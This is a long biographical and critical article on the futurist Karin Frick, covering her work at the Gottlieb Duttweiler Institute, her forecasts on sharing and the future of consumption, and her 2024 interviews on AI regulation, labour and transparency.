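# Karin Frick, economist and futurist: her career at the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute and after

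## Education, GDI Impuls and the institute in the 1990s

Karin Frick, born in 1960, is an economist and futurist from Liechtenstein who spent most of her working life at the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute (GDI), a think tank and conference centre in Rüschlikon near Zurich. She joined it in 1986, edited its magazine, later led its research as a member of the executive board, and left in January 2025. She is known for her studies and talks on consumers, markets and technology, especially on trends and countertrends. A countertrend is a development that runs against a dominant one, such as the return of vinyl records in the age of streaming. Most accounts of her career come from the GDI, companies that interviewed her and agencies that sell her talks. These accounts are consistent in outline but contain few dates for the early years.

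### The institute and its money

Gottlieb Duttweiler founded the Swiss retailer Migros in 1925 and turned it into a customer-owned cooperative in 1941. According to the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *History*, he and his wife Adele gave their 4.5-hectare estate at Rüschlikon to a foundation named "Im Grüene" on Christmas Day 1946, and stated in its deed that they wanted an international teaching and research institute on the land. Migros describes a more specific purpose, which was for business leaders and academics to study together how cooperatives could help restructure the economy. Duttweiler laid the foundation stone in February 1962 and died that June. The institute opened under his name in 1963.

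The institute's choice of subjects often caused controversy. It held meetings on late shop opening in 1964, cashless payment in shops in 1969 and organic farming in 1974. As director, Hans A. Pestalozzi, once Duttweiler's personal secretary, made the institute known abroad. He grew steadily more radical and lost the post in 1979 after publishing a book of social criticism, *After Us, The Future*. Christian Lutz was director from 1980 to 1998, so Frick started under him, and the experiments of the 1990s also took place during his tenure.

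The GDI earns money by selling services in futures research, innovation and leadership, and by renting out its rooms. It also receives support from the Migros Culture Percentage, a voluntary programme through which the Migros cooperatives pay for culture, education and social projects. The institute does not state in its history how much each source brings in. It calls itself independent, but Migros describes the relationship a little differently. In March 2026, the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's announcement *Nico Luchsinger appointed new CEO* (2026) used the phrase "the institute based in Rüschlikon", while the same sentence in Migros' version, *GDI*, begins "The Migros Group institute". The tie is relevant to Frick's work because a large retailer helps to fund the institute, and retail has been one of its main subjects since it opened.

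### Trend research and statistical forecasting

Frick's trade, trend research, has no settled definition. The sociologist Michaela Pfadenhauer placed it between market research and futures research in *Wie forschen Trendforscher?* (2004). Its practitioners try to spot social and cultural changes early, name them and judge how much they matter, mostly for companies. They use few standard procedures and prefer qualitative methods such as reading widely and interviewing people. Many do not claim to predict anything. Matthias Horx, one of the best-known German trend researchers, preferred to call the work a kind of ethnology of the present.

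A forecaster using a statistical model, by contrast, estimates how series of past figures move together and calculates a value for a future date, which anyone can later compare with what happened. Natale and Atanasiu (2025), in *Perspectives on the History of Forecasting*, define forecasting as the attempt to derive predictions from an analysis of the past. In their volume, the historian Laetitia Lenel follows business forecasting from an index that Harvard economists developed during the First World War to the company surveys of the German ifo Institute. Lenel finds that forecasting disappointed at every stage because forecasters missed crises, and that these failures pushed them to change their methods.

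It is seldom clear whether a trend description has failed. Frick's article in *Alles wird Gesundheit*, a 2006 issue of the GDI's magazine GDI Impuls, is an example. According to its summary, people would still want to travel but would expect less of their holidays, and geographical destinations would matter less in the future tourism market. Unlike a statistician's forecast of hotel nights in a given year, the summary gives no figure or date, so a tourism manager could use the idea but would struggle to tell when it had turned out wrong.

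Critics objected to this looseness. The social scientist Holger Rust, whose objections Pfadenhauer sets out, found trend researchers' predictions trivial, accused them of using scholarship without credit, and complained that they disclosed too little about their methods for others to check them. Pfadenhauer replied that Rust had relied on bestsellers, newspaper columns and media interviews. Trend researchers write much of that material to advertise themselves, and it reveals little about their work for clients. The reply is partly convincing, but Pfadenhauer was presenting a planned study and had no findings yet on how trend researchers worked in practice. David Bosshart, who also wrote in this dispute, later became Frick's director, leading the GDI from 1999 to 2020. He had argued in 1993 that the trend researcher's real contribution was interpreting data, by which he meant creatively reworking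 it.

The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute now describes a more orderly procedure. Its researchers begin with systematic literature reviews, use theories from economics and the social sciences, and gather evidence through interviews, surveys and experiments. They then build scenarios and test their findings in workshops with experts. This description may not reflect how the institute worked in 1986.

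Frick takes a position close to Horx's. In *Is artificial intelligence outstripping us?* (2024), an interview for the website of the insurer elipsLife, she called the future unpredictable and "a field of possibilities". She added that it almost never comes as a surprise, because it grows out of earlier developments and decisions, and new technologies usually take decades to establish themselves. On this view, the researcher's job is to examine openly the possibilities that most people examine without noticing.

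### Degree and citizenship

Frick grew up in Liechtenstein and graduated from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, according to the profile elipsLife printed with the interview. The *Stiftungsurkunde* (2014), the founding deed of the Liechtenstein think tank Stiftung Zukunft.li, supports both points. It appoints her to the board as "Lic. oec. HSG Karin Frick" and records her as a citizen of Liechtenstein.

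The letters stand for a licentiate in economics and business from the University of St. Gallen, abbreviated HSG in German. This was the university's regular degree, not a doctorate, before bachelor's and master's programmes replaced it. It shows that Frick completed a full course of study there, but not what she specialised in, since graduates in marketing and in economic theory could both hold the same title. Most of her profiles call her an economist, which is accurate in this broad sense but does not establish that she trained in econometrics or forecasting. None of the profiles gives a graduation year.

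The description "Swiss futurist" also needs qualifying. It fits where Frick worked, but the deed records her as a citizen of Liechtenstein. The founder did distinguish between nationalities, listing the other four board members as two Swiss citizens, an Austrian and another Liechtensteiner. The deed gives only one nationality for each person, so it does not rule out a second.

### Editor of GDI Impuls

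The only source for the start of Frick's career at the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute is the institute's own farewell text of 20 January 2025. *Karin Frick on 30 years of trend research at the GDI* dates her arrival to 1986, the year she turned 26, and describes her as editor of the institute's magazine. It says the post suited her because an editor could take an interest in everything. In a line the institute quotes, Frick said she valued the chance to see developments at their very beginning, when they were "not yet commercially interesting".

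GDI Impuls was a magazine for managers with an intellectual streak. A later issue, *Die Zukunft der Megatrends* (2011), illustrates its character. By then the magazine was a quarterly aimed at company decision-makers and people who dealt professionally with consumer society. It cost 35 Swiss francs a copy or 120 for an annual subscription. The publishers advertised past contributors such as Kofi Annan and Muhammad Yunus. The lead article, by the media theorist Norbert Bolz, explained how trends arise and why they provoke countertrends, a pairing that also runs through Frick's talks. The issue also covered fragrances, television cookery shows and a Brazilian flip-flop brand.

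It is less clear how long she edited the magazine, and with what rank. She is described as "editor" in the institute's farewell text, but as "editor-in-chief" in the agency profile Premium Speakers' *Karin Frick* and in the profile in Globalance's *Looking ahead to the future*, an interview for a Swiss bank. Neither profile gives years. Their wording is so close that both probably go back to one biographical note. If so, they count as one source for the higher title. She may have started as an editor and been promoted, but no dated promotion confirms this. Her 2006 article shows that she wrote for the magazine that summer, but not whether she edited it.

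The same two profiles also list her, again without dates, as managing director of swissfuture, the Swiss association for futures research. Swissfuture is a membership body that publishes its own magazine, which reached its fiftieth volume with *Design* (2023). That issue's masthead lists the association's office in Bern separately from its two co-presidents. If the association was organised similarly earlier, its managing director ran the office but did not preside over the association.

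Beyond its magazine, the association tried to establish a university department of futures studies in Switzerland but failed, according to Natale and Atanasiu. Their summary draws on a chapter co-written by Georges T. Roos, a co-president of swissfuture in 2023, so the association's own people concede the failure. Without such a department, people who wanted to study the future for a living had to find work elsewhere, including at institutes like the GDI.

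### A false grave, a confession machine and a boycott

Trend research boomed in the German-speaking countries in the 1990s, and for part of the decade the GDI ran experiments that few conference centres would have risked. The institute's farewell text includes these experiments in Frick's look back on her career.

In June 1993 the GDI held a conference on the "quality of experience". In the park around the building, a team of Berlin artists posing as archaeologists began to dig. Their leader, "Schmidt", told curious delegates, who believed him, that the team had found an Etruscan grave. The hoax was meant to let the audience feel how strongly a well-staged story can hold people.

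In March 1994, at an event on marketing as a service to the customer, the institute installed the "Automatic Confession Machine", an electronic confessional that the Canadian researcher Greg Garvey had designed to show how far technology had entered people's lives. The institute placed it in an area that marketing had so far treated as taboo. Frick tried it and received a penance of 911 Hail Marys. The same year, the GDI handed out "energy survival kits" for a techno event at the Hallenstadion, an arena in Zurich.

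The boycott conference followed in autumn 1995. That spring Shell and the environmental group Greenpeace had fought over the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation that Shell wanted to sink at sea, and drivers in several countries had boycotted Shell's filling stations. During the dispute, the GDI ran a seminar on "panic strategies". Unlike the dig and the confessional, the boycott conference has no stated lesson, but its timing suggests one. Customers had just shown that they could organise against a company, and the institute's business audience had reason to learn how.

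This account comes from the institute itself, some thirty years later. The institute credits the events to the GDI and does not say which of them, if any, Frick devised or organised. It also held more conventional meetings in the season of the boycott conference. Annelise Zwez's newspaper report *Symposium zu Kooperationsformen in der Kultur* (12 October 1995) covers a GDI symposium on cooperation in the arts that involved the arts council Pro Helvetia and the Federal Office of Culture, among others.

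Frick is quoted only briefly on this period. She remembered the years after the collapse of communism as a time when "so much was unclear, so much was possible", and not only at the GDI. She said the institute simply made as much use of those possibilities as it could. The surrounding commentary is the institute's own. The institute described itself as a playground for the "creative class", a term the American economist Richard Florida introduced in 2002, and added that what marks this class today is called "woke" and may now be in decline. It also drew a parallel between the early 1990s and Donald Trump's second term. None of this commentary is presented as a quotation from Frick, so it is not evidence of her politics.

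### 1986 and "30 years"

The farewell text is inconsistent about how long Frick worked at the institute. From 1986 to January 2025 is more than 38 years, but the institute gives "30 years" in both the headline and the introduction and mentions no break. A later start would not explain the difference, because thirty years before January 2025 is January 1995, and the same text places her at the confession machine in March 1994.

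An interruption in her time at the GDI would fit both figures. Her profiles mention "various positions" since her degree, including the swissfuture post, but do not show whether she held that post alongside her work at the GDI or instead of it. The thirty years could equally be a loose round number or a count of her trend research alone. The 1986 date is more specific and is the better one to use for when she first joined, but it does not establish that she worked there without a gap until 2025.

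## Head of research and executive-board member, about 2000 to 2023

When Frick handed over the research department in 2022, the GDI credited her with shaping its agenda for "almost thirty years", which would mean since about 1993. This suggests that the "30 years" in the farewell text also referred to her influence on the institute's research, not to her whole time there.

On 1 November 2022, Johannes C. Bauer took over from Frick as leader of the GDI's research department, with the title Head of Think Tank, and joined the executive board. Bauer is a behavioural scientist and former strategy consultant for retail and consumer-goods companies. Frick became principal researcher and concentrated on her own research projects, publications and talks.

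The start of her leadership is less certain. According to profiles from 2024, she was on the executive board for more than 20 years. If she left it when Bauer joined, as she probably did, she had been a member since autumn 2002 at the latest. The 20 years refer only to the board, so she may not have led the research department for all of that time.

Commenting on the change, Frick called succession one of the biggest challenges for small and medium-sized companies and advised them to start handing over management tasks early. She kept publishing afterwards, and GDI's *Dr. Johannes C. Bauer* lists her as co-author, with Christine Schäfer and Bauer, of the European Food Trends Report 2023. In November 2026, four years after the handover, Premium Speakers still presented her as Head of Think Tank and a board member.

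The agency lists her lecture topics as including housing, trust, the future of conferences, social media and health, and the methods of trend research. One talk, "Statusfaction", is about a move from conspicuous to conscious consumption. Status was an old interest of hers. The catalogue of the German economics library ZBW lists her *Gucci und Kinder* (2008), on how status was being redefined, *Sharity* (2013), written with Hauser and Gürtler, and *Oh!ffice* (2022), on the future of the workplace.

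### From a client's question to a finished study

Companies and other clients commission and pay for some of the department's studies. A client might start by asking how it will sell its products in ten years' time. According to GDI's *Our Future Research for Your Success*, the institute and the client then define the questions and goals together, so that the study fits the client's needs. Researchers gather evidence in the institute's usual way and can call on outside research partners. The GDI does not state whether the client also has a say in the findings.

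The imprint of the study that the GDI published with the audit and consulting firm KPMG in 2019 lists four authors and a GDI research team of seven that included Frick. Detlef Gürtler edited the text, outside firms handled proofreading and layout, and the artist Tom White supplied a series of images.

The GDI lists its head of research, the Head of Think Tank, as the contact for companies that want a study, so the holder of the post deals with clients before the research begins. Frick also researched and wrote, as the 2019 imprint shows. In 2022 she gave up mainly management duties. The imprint does not specify who wrote which part of the text, so it would be wrong to credit her alone with the ideas in it.

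### Sharity

Frick wrote *Sharity. Die Zukunft des Teilens* ("the future of sharing") with Mirjam Hauser and Gürtler. The GDI published the 47-page study in March 2013. Tabea Grob, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, dates the spread of the term "sharing economy" in Switzerland to the same year. Grob's *Sharing Economy* (2019) draws on about three months of fieldwork among Swiss sharing companies and their users in spring 2017.

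At a panel discussion reported in Newly Swissed's *4 Sharing Economy Services You Should Know*, Frick argued that earlier generations shared things as a matter of course, until mass production made goods so cheap that people no longer needed to. Social media and mobile computing, she said, then made sharing attractive again. She concluded, "Sharing and using are becoming normal again. Buying and owning the exception."

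Grob's work helps to explain why the technology mattered. Siblings had always shared clothes, and farmers had shared machines, but only with people they knew. Online platforms connect strangers, which gives people many more things to borrow. Strangers also need a reason to trust each other, and platforms provide one through mutual ratings and outside checks. These systems were only a few years old when Grob wrote, which is why the sharing economy did not take off with the early internet.

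Frick's prediction had no deadline and no measure of what would count as normal, but later studies show how far sharing had spread. *Participation in the Sharing Economy* (Andreotti, Anselmi and colleagues, 2017) found that 27.8% of Europeans took part. Participants were younger and better off than average, and the researchers still called sharing an elite phenomenon. In November 2020, vzbv's *Sharing Economy* (2020), a survey of 1,045 people for the federation of German consumer organisations, found that sharing services were widely known but that most of them were used by fewer than one in five people. Even these figures make the prediction look more accurate than it was, because someone who rents a holiday flat through a platform once a year may own everything else.

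Car sharing supports Frick's case better. The Swiss car-sharing company Mobility calculates that each of its cars replaces 18 private ones on average, with 23 in cities and 9.5 in rural areas. But Mobility has only about 3,000 vehicles, so the company's own figures suggest that it has replaced about 54,000 private cars in a country with more than four million.

Renting does not always reduce buying, either. A chain of hardware stores in Grob's fieldwork rented out tools through a sharing platform. Its head was not worried about losing sales, because customers who came to collect a tool also bought their building materials there.

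The result also depends on what counts as sharing. Grob found no accepted definition, and people disagreed about whether music streaming belonged to the sharing economy. If it does, Frick was right about music, where access has largely replaced ownership. For cars, tools and most other household goods, owning was still the norm when these surveys were made, and her prediction had not come true.

### The End of Consumption as We Know It

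Six years after *Sharity*, Frick returned, with much larger claims, to the idea of using things without owning them in *The End of Consumption as We Know It* (Bosshart, Frick and colleagues, 2019). Her co-authors were David Bosshart, then the GDI's director, and Stephan Fetsch and Holger Wildgrube of KPMG. The four took music as their model. Streaming had nearly wiped out music shops, even though people still wanted music and the business was healthy. They expected other kinds of retail, particularly department stores, to go the same way.

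Bosshart, Frick and colleagues (2019) expected the change to start with data. In the German edition, *Das Ende des Konsums*, they described a world in which products, services and infrastructure constantly exchange information without anyone noticing. Companies rich in data would prosper, while those that could not make money from it would fall into "data poverty" and become uncompetitive, because their sales would no longer cover the costs of an industrial-age business.

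Software would then take over buying in stages. An excerpt published by the GDI (2019) lists predictive models, new ways for people and machines to communicate, automated customer service and machine learning that controls the supply chain. The final stage is "Magic Commerce", in which a person only has to express or think a wish for the thing to appear. Since people in a rich society already have most of what they want, a good assistant would also have to surprise them with things they were not looking for.

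GDI's *Silent Commerce* (2019) gives the example of someone who wants a cup of hot chocolate made from fair-trade cocoa. A digital assistant, which already holds this person's priorities, contacts the assistants of all the cafés nearby. It checks further conditions, such as equal pay for women and men or payment in a preferred currency. If several cafés qualify, it invites bids and accepts the best offer. In this model, the machines make each individual decision out of the customer's sight, using criteria the customer has set once.

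Bosshart and colleagues' boldest prediction was that most people would have a direct, wireless link between brain and computer, which would replace phones, tablets and voice assistants. The brain would become the "point of sale", and companies would sell artificial experiences, memories and dreams.

GDI's *No “Either Or”* (2019) called the resulting mixture of virtual and real consumption "vireal". According to the paper, people would still have basic needs that only physical goods could meet, but the physical part of consumption would become entangled with digital and neurological parts. It might become impossible to tell the artificial from the natural. Someone who could not afford an object, for instance, would receive a virtual version, and the difference would no longer matter. The term does not mean that online shopping replaces shops.

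### What can be checked so far

Many of the 2019 study's forecasts are too far in the future to test, and their dates are inconsistent. The German summary predicts that today's products, shops and retail trade will largely disappear within three decades, by about 2049. The excerpt on vireal consumption expects the same change by the end of the century. If ordinary supermarkets still exist in 2049, the forecast could be judged wrong by the first date but not yet by the second.

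The scenarios are also hard to test because they cover such a wide range that nearly any future would match at least one of them. Bosshart and colleagues offered five, from "AI Commerce", in which algorithms decide what people consume, to "Romantic Commerce", in which shopping stays analogue and has a human touch. Including "Romantic Commerce", a typical countertrend in Frick's sense, widens the range but makes the study more useful for planning, since a retailer can prepare for both.

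One nearer-term forecast was that it would "soon" be normal for smart assistants to fulfil all kinds of personal wishes. On 29 September 2025 OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched a system for buying goods within a ChatGPT conversation, starting with the marketplace Etsy. ScheerPost's *OpenAI slipped shopping into 800 million ChatGPT users' chats* (2025) included an analysis by marketing researchers, who saw the launch as the start of the biggest change in shopping since the smartphone. In their example, the user asks for flowers, looks at the suggestions and taps a button to buy. The software does the search and makes the shortlist, but the customer still makes the final decision. Shopping has moved in the direction forecast, but this took at least six years, and the hot-chocolate model went further than the ChatGPT system.

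The study's tender also works as described only if the assistant acts solely for the buyer, and the excerpt does not explain who would ensure that. MIT IDE, the digital-economy initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says consumer agents are still at a preliminary stage and warns that an agent supplied by a platform may never show a competitor's better product. A café that belonged to the right platform could then win the order without making the best offer.

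The GDI's later report *Going Shopping is Dead* (Scheidegger, Bauer and Bieser, 2023) cited a representative Swiss study in which 30% of people of working age were often or almost always under time pressure. Shoppers had come to see shopping as tedious and no longer as a pleasant way to spend free time. This fits the idea that people would gladly leave routine purchases to a machine, but it fits less well with another forecast from 2019, that physical stores would turn into entertainment centres. *Going Shopping is Dead* did call for more pleasant shops, but it also advised retailers to be faster and closer to their customers, which assumes that physical shops have a future. In January 2023 the newspaper *Der Bund* reported that the discounters Lidl and Aldi were pushing into Bern's neighbourhoods, in a story the GDI lists among Bauer's press coverage.

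By 2025 the institute was asking more practical questions about AI. For *Smart and Human* (2025), researchers surveyed more than 3,000 consumers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria and about 300 retail managers in Germany and Switzerland. They asked about customers' worries and companies' investment plans, and considered where human skills would remain essential. They assumed that retailers would still have employees and customers and would want to use AI well.

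Many people agree with the 2019 study's forecast. In a survey of 2,000 German adults for the Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen, a German foundation for futures research, 56% expected hardly any physical shops to be left in 20 years, as did 63% of those aged 18 to 34. The survey is evidence of how plausible the forecast sounds, but not of whether it is correct.

### Abundance and a new class system

In the foreword to the 2019 study, Fetsch wrote that the authors had deliberately left out what the change would require of individuals and society. Frick took up some of those questions in her interview with Globalance. The interview probably dates from late 2019 or the first half of 2020, because she mentions a 2019 book by the scientist James Lovelock and gives his age as 100.

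She started from the difference between physical and digital goods. If one person eats an apple, nobody else can have it, but any number of people can listen to the same digital recording. She argued that abundance is therefore normal in a data-driven economy, and that rules made for scarcity no longer apply. Success depends on intangible things such as data, skills, networks and attention.

Abundance of this kind does not make people equal, because the data behind the products can still belong to a few. Frick described a loop in which more data improves a product, and the better product then attracts more data and more talented people, who improve it again. She expected a new class system to follow. A small upper class would run the system, a broad middle class would adapt to it, and the system would keep a growing lower class docile. A few outsiders would try to withdraw.

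One sentence in the English version links entrenched hierarchies to companies having *less* control over data. This may be a translation error, since her loop favours the companies that have the most. Her wider point is that who controls the data matters more than how digital a product is. She did not think people would resist for long, because in her view convenience always wins.

### Clients, peer review and independence

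KPMG advises companies, and Fetsch was the partner in charge of its retail business. A study warning retailers that they must become technology companies or fail is also good advertising for a firm that can help them make that change. Two of the four authors were from KPMG, which was also one of the two publishers and supplied the foreword. The study had no independent academic publisher. *Sharity*, by Frick and colleagues, had no co-publisher like KPMG, but a Swiss university repository marks it as "not peer-reviewed".

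The GDI replies that it is Switzerland's oldest independent think tank and combines methods from the natural, economic and social sciences. This reply has some merit, since the study openly discloses KPMG's role, and Fetsch admitted in the foreword that any such picture of the future had a considerable chance of being wrong. He presented the work as a prompt for discussion that had grown out of years of speculative conversations. The forecast was also uncomfortable for Migros, the retailer that helps fund the institute.

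However, a client can still have a good deal of influence over commissioned work that is independent in this sense. The client helps to set the questions, so every answer in a study can be honest even though the question that would have hurt the client was left out. Peer review could have made the authors settle on one time frame and explain why a pattern from music, which can be copied at almost no cost, should also hold for furniture or food. It would not have shown whether the forecasts were right, since no reviewer can check predictions for 2049.

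The institute's commercial ties became closer after Frick stepped down as head of research. In January 2024 it announced that it now sold innovation consulting and leadership development as well as research (GDI, 2024). Its consultants would explain to individual companies what the think tank's findings meant for them, which gives the GDI a financial interest in finding trends that companies will pay to respond to.

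## Interviews on artificial intelligence and freelance work, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, her last full year at the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, Frick gave at least three interviews about artificial intelligence (AI). The institute published one of them, *"Self-thought" will become a quality feature*, on 8 February. It helped promote the institute's 20th European Trend Day, a conference on 13 March called "AI buddy: redefining social relationships", so most of the questions were about relationships between people. In *When the motor came along, horses didn't all of a sudden become extinct*, the journalist Bettina Bhend interviewed her about work and ageing for the Swiss arm of the consulting firm PwC. That interview is undated, but its web address contains the year 2024. The insurer elipsLife published its interview in November as part of a series on sick-pay and accident insurance, so it asked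 about anxious employees and liability.

### Software that learns

Frick told elipsLife that she understood AI as software that can learn, unlike the programs people had used for decades. It answers questions from unstructured data, such as ordinary text, with growing independence, and people can talk to it instead of programming it. She also said it "continues to evolve by itself". That was misleading for the chat systems of 2024, because their makers left each model largely unchanged after release until they trained the next version.

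In February she had been more interested in how talking to a machine affects people. Human language, she told the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, turns AI into a kind of imaginary person, who can be a slave, coach, doctor, boss, friend or pet. She expected anyone looking for help to ask AI first. At best, this would free people from depending on experts, whose knowledge gives them power. Both sides in a negotiation would have similar information, and everyone could get advice on money or diet that was once only for premium customers. At worst, people would feel powerless and manipulated by systems they did not understand.

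The hopeful part of this and her earlier warning that control over data would produce a new class system can both be true, though they seem to conflict. For example, a landlord and a tenant may get equally good advice from the same chatbot, while the company that runs it learns more about both of them than they learn about the company.

### Pain and error

When elipsLife asked why AI should be any less fallible than the people who make it, Frick said that it was of course fallible. She considered this inherent because software feels no pain, whereas a person who eats the wrong thing gets a stomach ache and learns from it. She also said that AI lacked a sense of morality, at least for the time being.

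The argument confuses pain with the information that pain provides. To learn from a mistake, a system needs a signal that it made one and a way to change its behaviour. In machine learning, the signal can be a number. The program calculates how far its output is from the desired result and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Programs have learned to play chess far better than any person without minding when they lost. The idea that a system without pain must learn poorly also does not fit Frick's own remarks. She said in the same interview that the software learned extremely quickly and people slowly, and in February that AI already did many things better than humans.

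A narrower version of her argument is more convincing. An adviser who makes a serious mistake may lose sleep, a client or a licence, and that prospect makes people careful, whereas a chatbot has nothing to lose. This is a reason to make sure that some person or company is held responsible for the chatbot's mistakes, but it is little help in judging how often the chatbot makes them.

### Fear of losing an income

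Frick said that because "our social system is geared towards earned income", a machine that takes over someone's work also takes away that person's livelihood. She thought people feared this rather than technology itself, and told Bhend that nobody fears a better pacemaker. She told elipsLife that many employees did not know what they would be needed for once AI did their jobs, and that companies had no real answer either.

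She also explained why companies would go ahead anyway. Their main goal is always to cut costs, and because software now learns faster than people do, it makes economic sense to invest more in software than in staff. She saw "enormous socio-political risks" if companies in general did this.

Frick was fairly confident about Switzerland, saying that its well-educated population could keep up with technological change and that the country was wealthy enough to fund a welfare state for those left behind. Both protections are weaker than she suggested. Swiss old-age and unemployment insurance depend heavily on contributions from wages, so a large loss of paid work would also reduce the money available to support the people affected.

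The early evidence on education is mixed. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und die Berufe der Zukunft*, Goop, Hosp and Lorenz (2025) studied the effect of AI on jobs in Liechtenstein for Zukunft.li, the think tank on whose board Frick sits. They cite research from ETH Zurich that found unemployment already rising among Swiss programmers, software developers and systems analysts, who are generally well educated. In their own analysis, 37% of workers living in Liechtenstein were in occupations where they compete with AI. Another 33% were in occupations that AI is more likely to strengthen, including doctors, teachers and managers.

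The 37% comes from a relative ranking of occupations and is not a forecast of job losses. Goop, Hosp and Lorenz scored 33 occupations on how far AI could enter the work and on whether it would assist or replace the worker, then divided them at the median of each score. About half of all occupations would therefore count as strongly affected even if AI were much weaker or much stronger than it is. The data on who does which job come from the 2020 census and leave out commuters, on whom Liechtenstein's companies rely. The paper does support Frick's view that the fear has some basis, particularly among office workers.

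Frick thought bosses might not always win. She told Bhend about an unnamed research experiment in which managers resisted the introduction of generative AI, which produces text or images. The managers felt redundant because their staff had started asking the AI for advice instead of them.

Her example of a good outcome was nursing. Robots would clean rooms, do laundry and help wash patients, and carers would "hopefully" have more time to talk to patients. She made much the same point in February. This outcome is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with what she said in November about companies and costs. A nursing home that saves an hour of work per shift can let carers spend that hour with patients or employ fewer carers, and the robot does not affect which it chooses. Frick came close to saying this when she told elipsLife that the value of the time gained depends on what people and companies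 do with it.

### The black box

Frick's main political worry was that AI would become a "mega black box", a system that nobody can see into but that society allows to make many decisions. She told elipsLife that someone would always want to take control of it, because they could then influence many decisions at once. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice the interference, since they cannot follow how the system makes its decisions. Frick said that political disputes already showed this struggle for control, though she did not name any, and called the system "undemocratic and somewhat out of control".

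Frick proposed transparency as a remedy for the secrecy. To counter the concentration of power, she wanted society to set a technology's limits democratically rather than leave them to a few corporations. Both are needed, because publishing how a system works does not change who owns it. She did not explain which body should set the limits, or what a small country could do about a system run from California.

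The dangers she described in these interviews, mainly misuse, opacity, concentrated power and lost work, all come from what people do with AI or fail to understand about it. She did not discuss AI that pursues its own aims against its makers' wishes, a central concern of AI safety researchers. She said that a robot might be the boss in some teams and that AI would advise politicians but not govern "for the time being", but in both cases she was describing a job that people might give to a machine.

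### Approval, labels and liability

Frick wanted regulation to grow with the risk. In February her examples were nuclear power and biotechnology, which have strict authorisation laws. In November she cited medicines, saying that makers have to prove their products do not have serious side effects. The real standard is looser, since regulators approve many drugs with serious side effects when the benefits outweigh them. It is also much harder to decide what a test before release should cover for a general chatbot, which may write a poem and then comment on a rash, than for a medicine, which has a defined use that its maker can test on patients.

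She rejected the idea that rules hold back innovation. If a government announces that it will ban plastic in five years, she told Bhend, inventors have legal certainty and can work on replacements. The state should set the framework and leave the solutions to inventors. This works well when legislators know what they want to get rid of, but with AI they often have to regulate uses that nobody has thought of yet.

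Her case for labelling started from virtual influencers, computer-generated figures who advertise to followers on social media. She argued that software in human form is more enticing and can therefore manipulate people more easily. Because people need to know to whom they are delegating a decision, she said, an AI that looks and speaks like a human being should be identifiable as AI. In February she had also expected proof of origin for texts, images and videos, as there is for food, with "self-thought" as a mark of quality. That would be harder to achieve than labelling, because a paragraph someone wrote may be word for word the same as one copied from a chatbot.

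European Union law now covers much of what she asked for on labelling. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark artificially generated content. It set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties begin. The Act also follows her principle that stricter rules should apply where the risk is greater, but it does not require the kind of approval that medicines need. For example, software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk and must meet certain requirements before sale, but its provider usually checks this itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

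Switzerland has been more cautious. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adapt existing laws mainly sector by sector, instead of copying the AI Act. It planned to have a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026.

Frick told elipsLife that the question of liability was unresolved, citing a chatbot whose information costs a customer a lot of money and a wrong medical diagnosis. She expected the lack of rules to slow AI down in some industries, which might at least keep the number of providers from growing uncontrollably. That benefit is doubtful, because uncertainty about liability tends to deter careful companies more than reckless ones.

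The EU had adopted a new product liability directive in October 2024, shortly before the interview. It treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, but it does not bind Switzerland. The directive would help only in the medical case, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial losses. The customer with the bad chatbot would have to rely on other law.

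### Do technologies become natural?

When Bhend asked whether there could be too much technology, Frick said she did not think so, because technologies "become naturalised over time". She gave the examples of electricity, cooking on a stove and clothes made of synthetic fibres, which people see as part of everyday life once they are no longer new. She concluded that technology constantly changes rather than always increasing. In February she had made the same point about AI, saying that in the medium term people would treat it like electricity, without which nothing works and which they notice only when it fails.

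This convincingly explains what people notice, but it does not answer Bhend's question, because people can stop noticing something even as it becomes more common. A familiar technology can also be harmful. Leaded petrol poisoned people throughout the decades it was in everyday use.

The argument is compatible with her warning about the black box, but the two together are more worrying than either is alone. Everyone in a building notices a power cut, but a person may never find out that an opaque system wrongly turned down their loan or overlooked a tumour on their scan. People who pay attention only when something fails would then not pay attention at all. Electricity became safe to ignore because of fuses, wiring standards and inspections, which support Frick's call for regulation better than her nuclear example does. Labels are also useful because they stop AI from blending into the background.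 Frick did not make these connections in the three interviews, although her optimism about naturalisation depends on them.

She was more persuasive on why some technologies spread faster than others. She told Bhend that technologies need a business case to pay for the research, and that they spread more slowly if they require new infrastructure. Above all, people have to use them, and people want convenience. Chatbots did well on all three points, since they ran on phones and computers that people already had. Goop, Hosp and Lorenz likewise report that language models reached IT occupations early because they were easy to obtain and to build into existing work. The researchers they cite expect the effects to come later where firms must first retrain staff or rebuild machines.

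The interview's title comes from her answer about digital detox, vinyl records and home-grown vegetables. Frick said that horses did not die out when the car arrived, and that some people still enjoy riding them. She called such things niches, "islands" that live on nostalgia and exoticism, and said explicitly that they were not a countermovement. This is a modest view of countertrends for someone who regularly lectures on them. A niche can last a long time and support a business, but on this account it does not push back the main trend.

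### Leaving the institute

The GDI's farewell text of January 2025 does not give Frick's last working day. Its passage on naturalisation is almost word for word the same as in the PwC interview, so the institute may have reused it. In the newer material, Frick hoped for "social innovations", among which the institute included a revival of very old ideas such as family, friendship and a sense of community. The institute also listed the democratisation of AI among the challenges that technology both creates and helps to solve. Frick thought biology would be the next leading science, and that most of the words for what it will make possible do not exist yet.

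Since then she has worked for herself. *Geschäftsbericht 2024* (Hosp, Lorenz and Rebmann-Hilti), the annual report of Zukunft.li, already lists her as a freelance futurist ("Freischaffende Zukunftsforscherin"). She may still have gone freelance only in 2025, since the auditors did not sign off the accounts until 24 February 2025, a month after the farewell. *Jahresbericht* (Goop, Hosp and colleagues), the report for 2025, uses the same description. Neither report mentions her clients. Premium Speakers still offers her talks, so she probably lectures as part of her work.

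### Zukunft.li and other board seats

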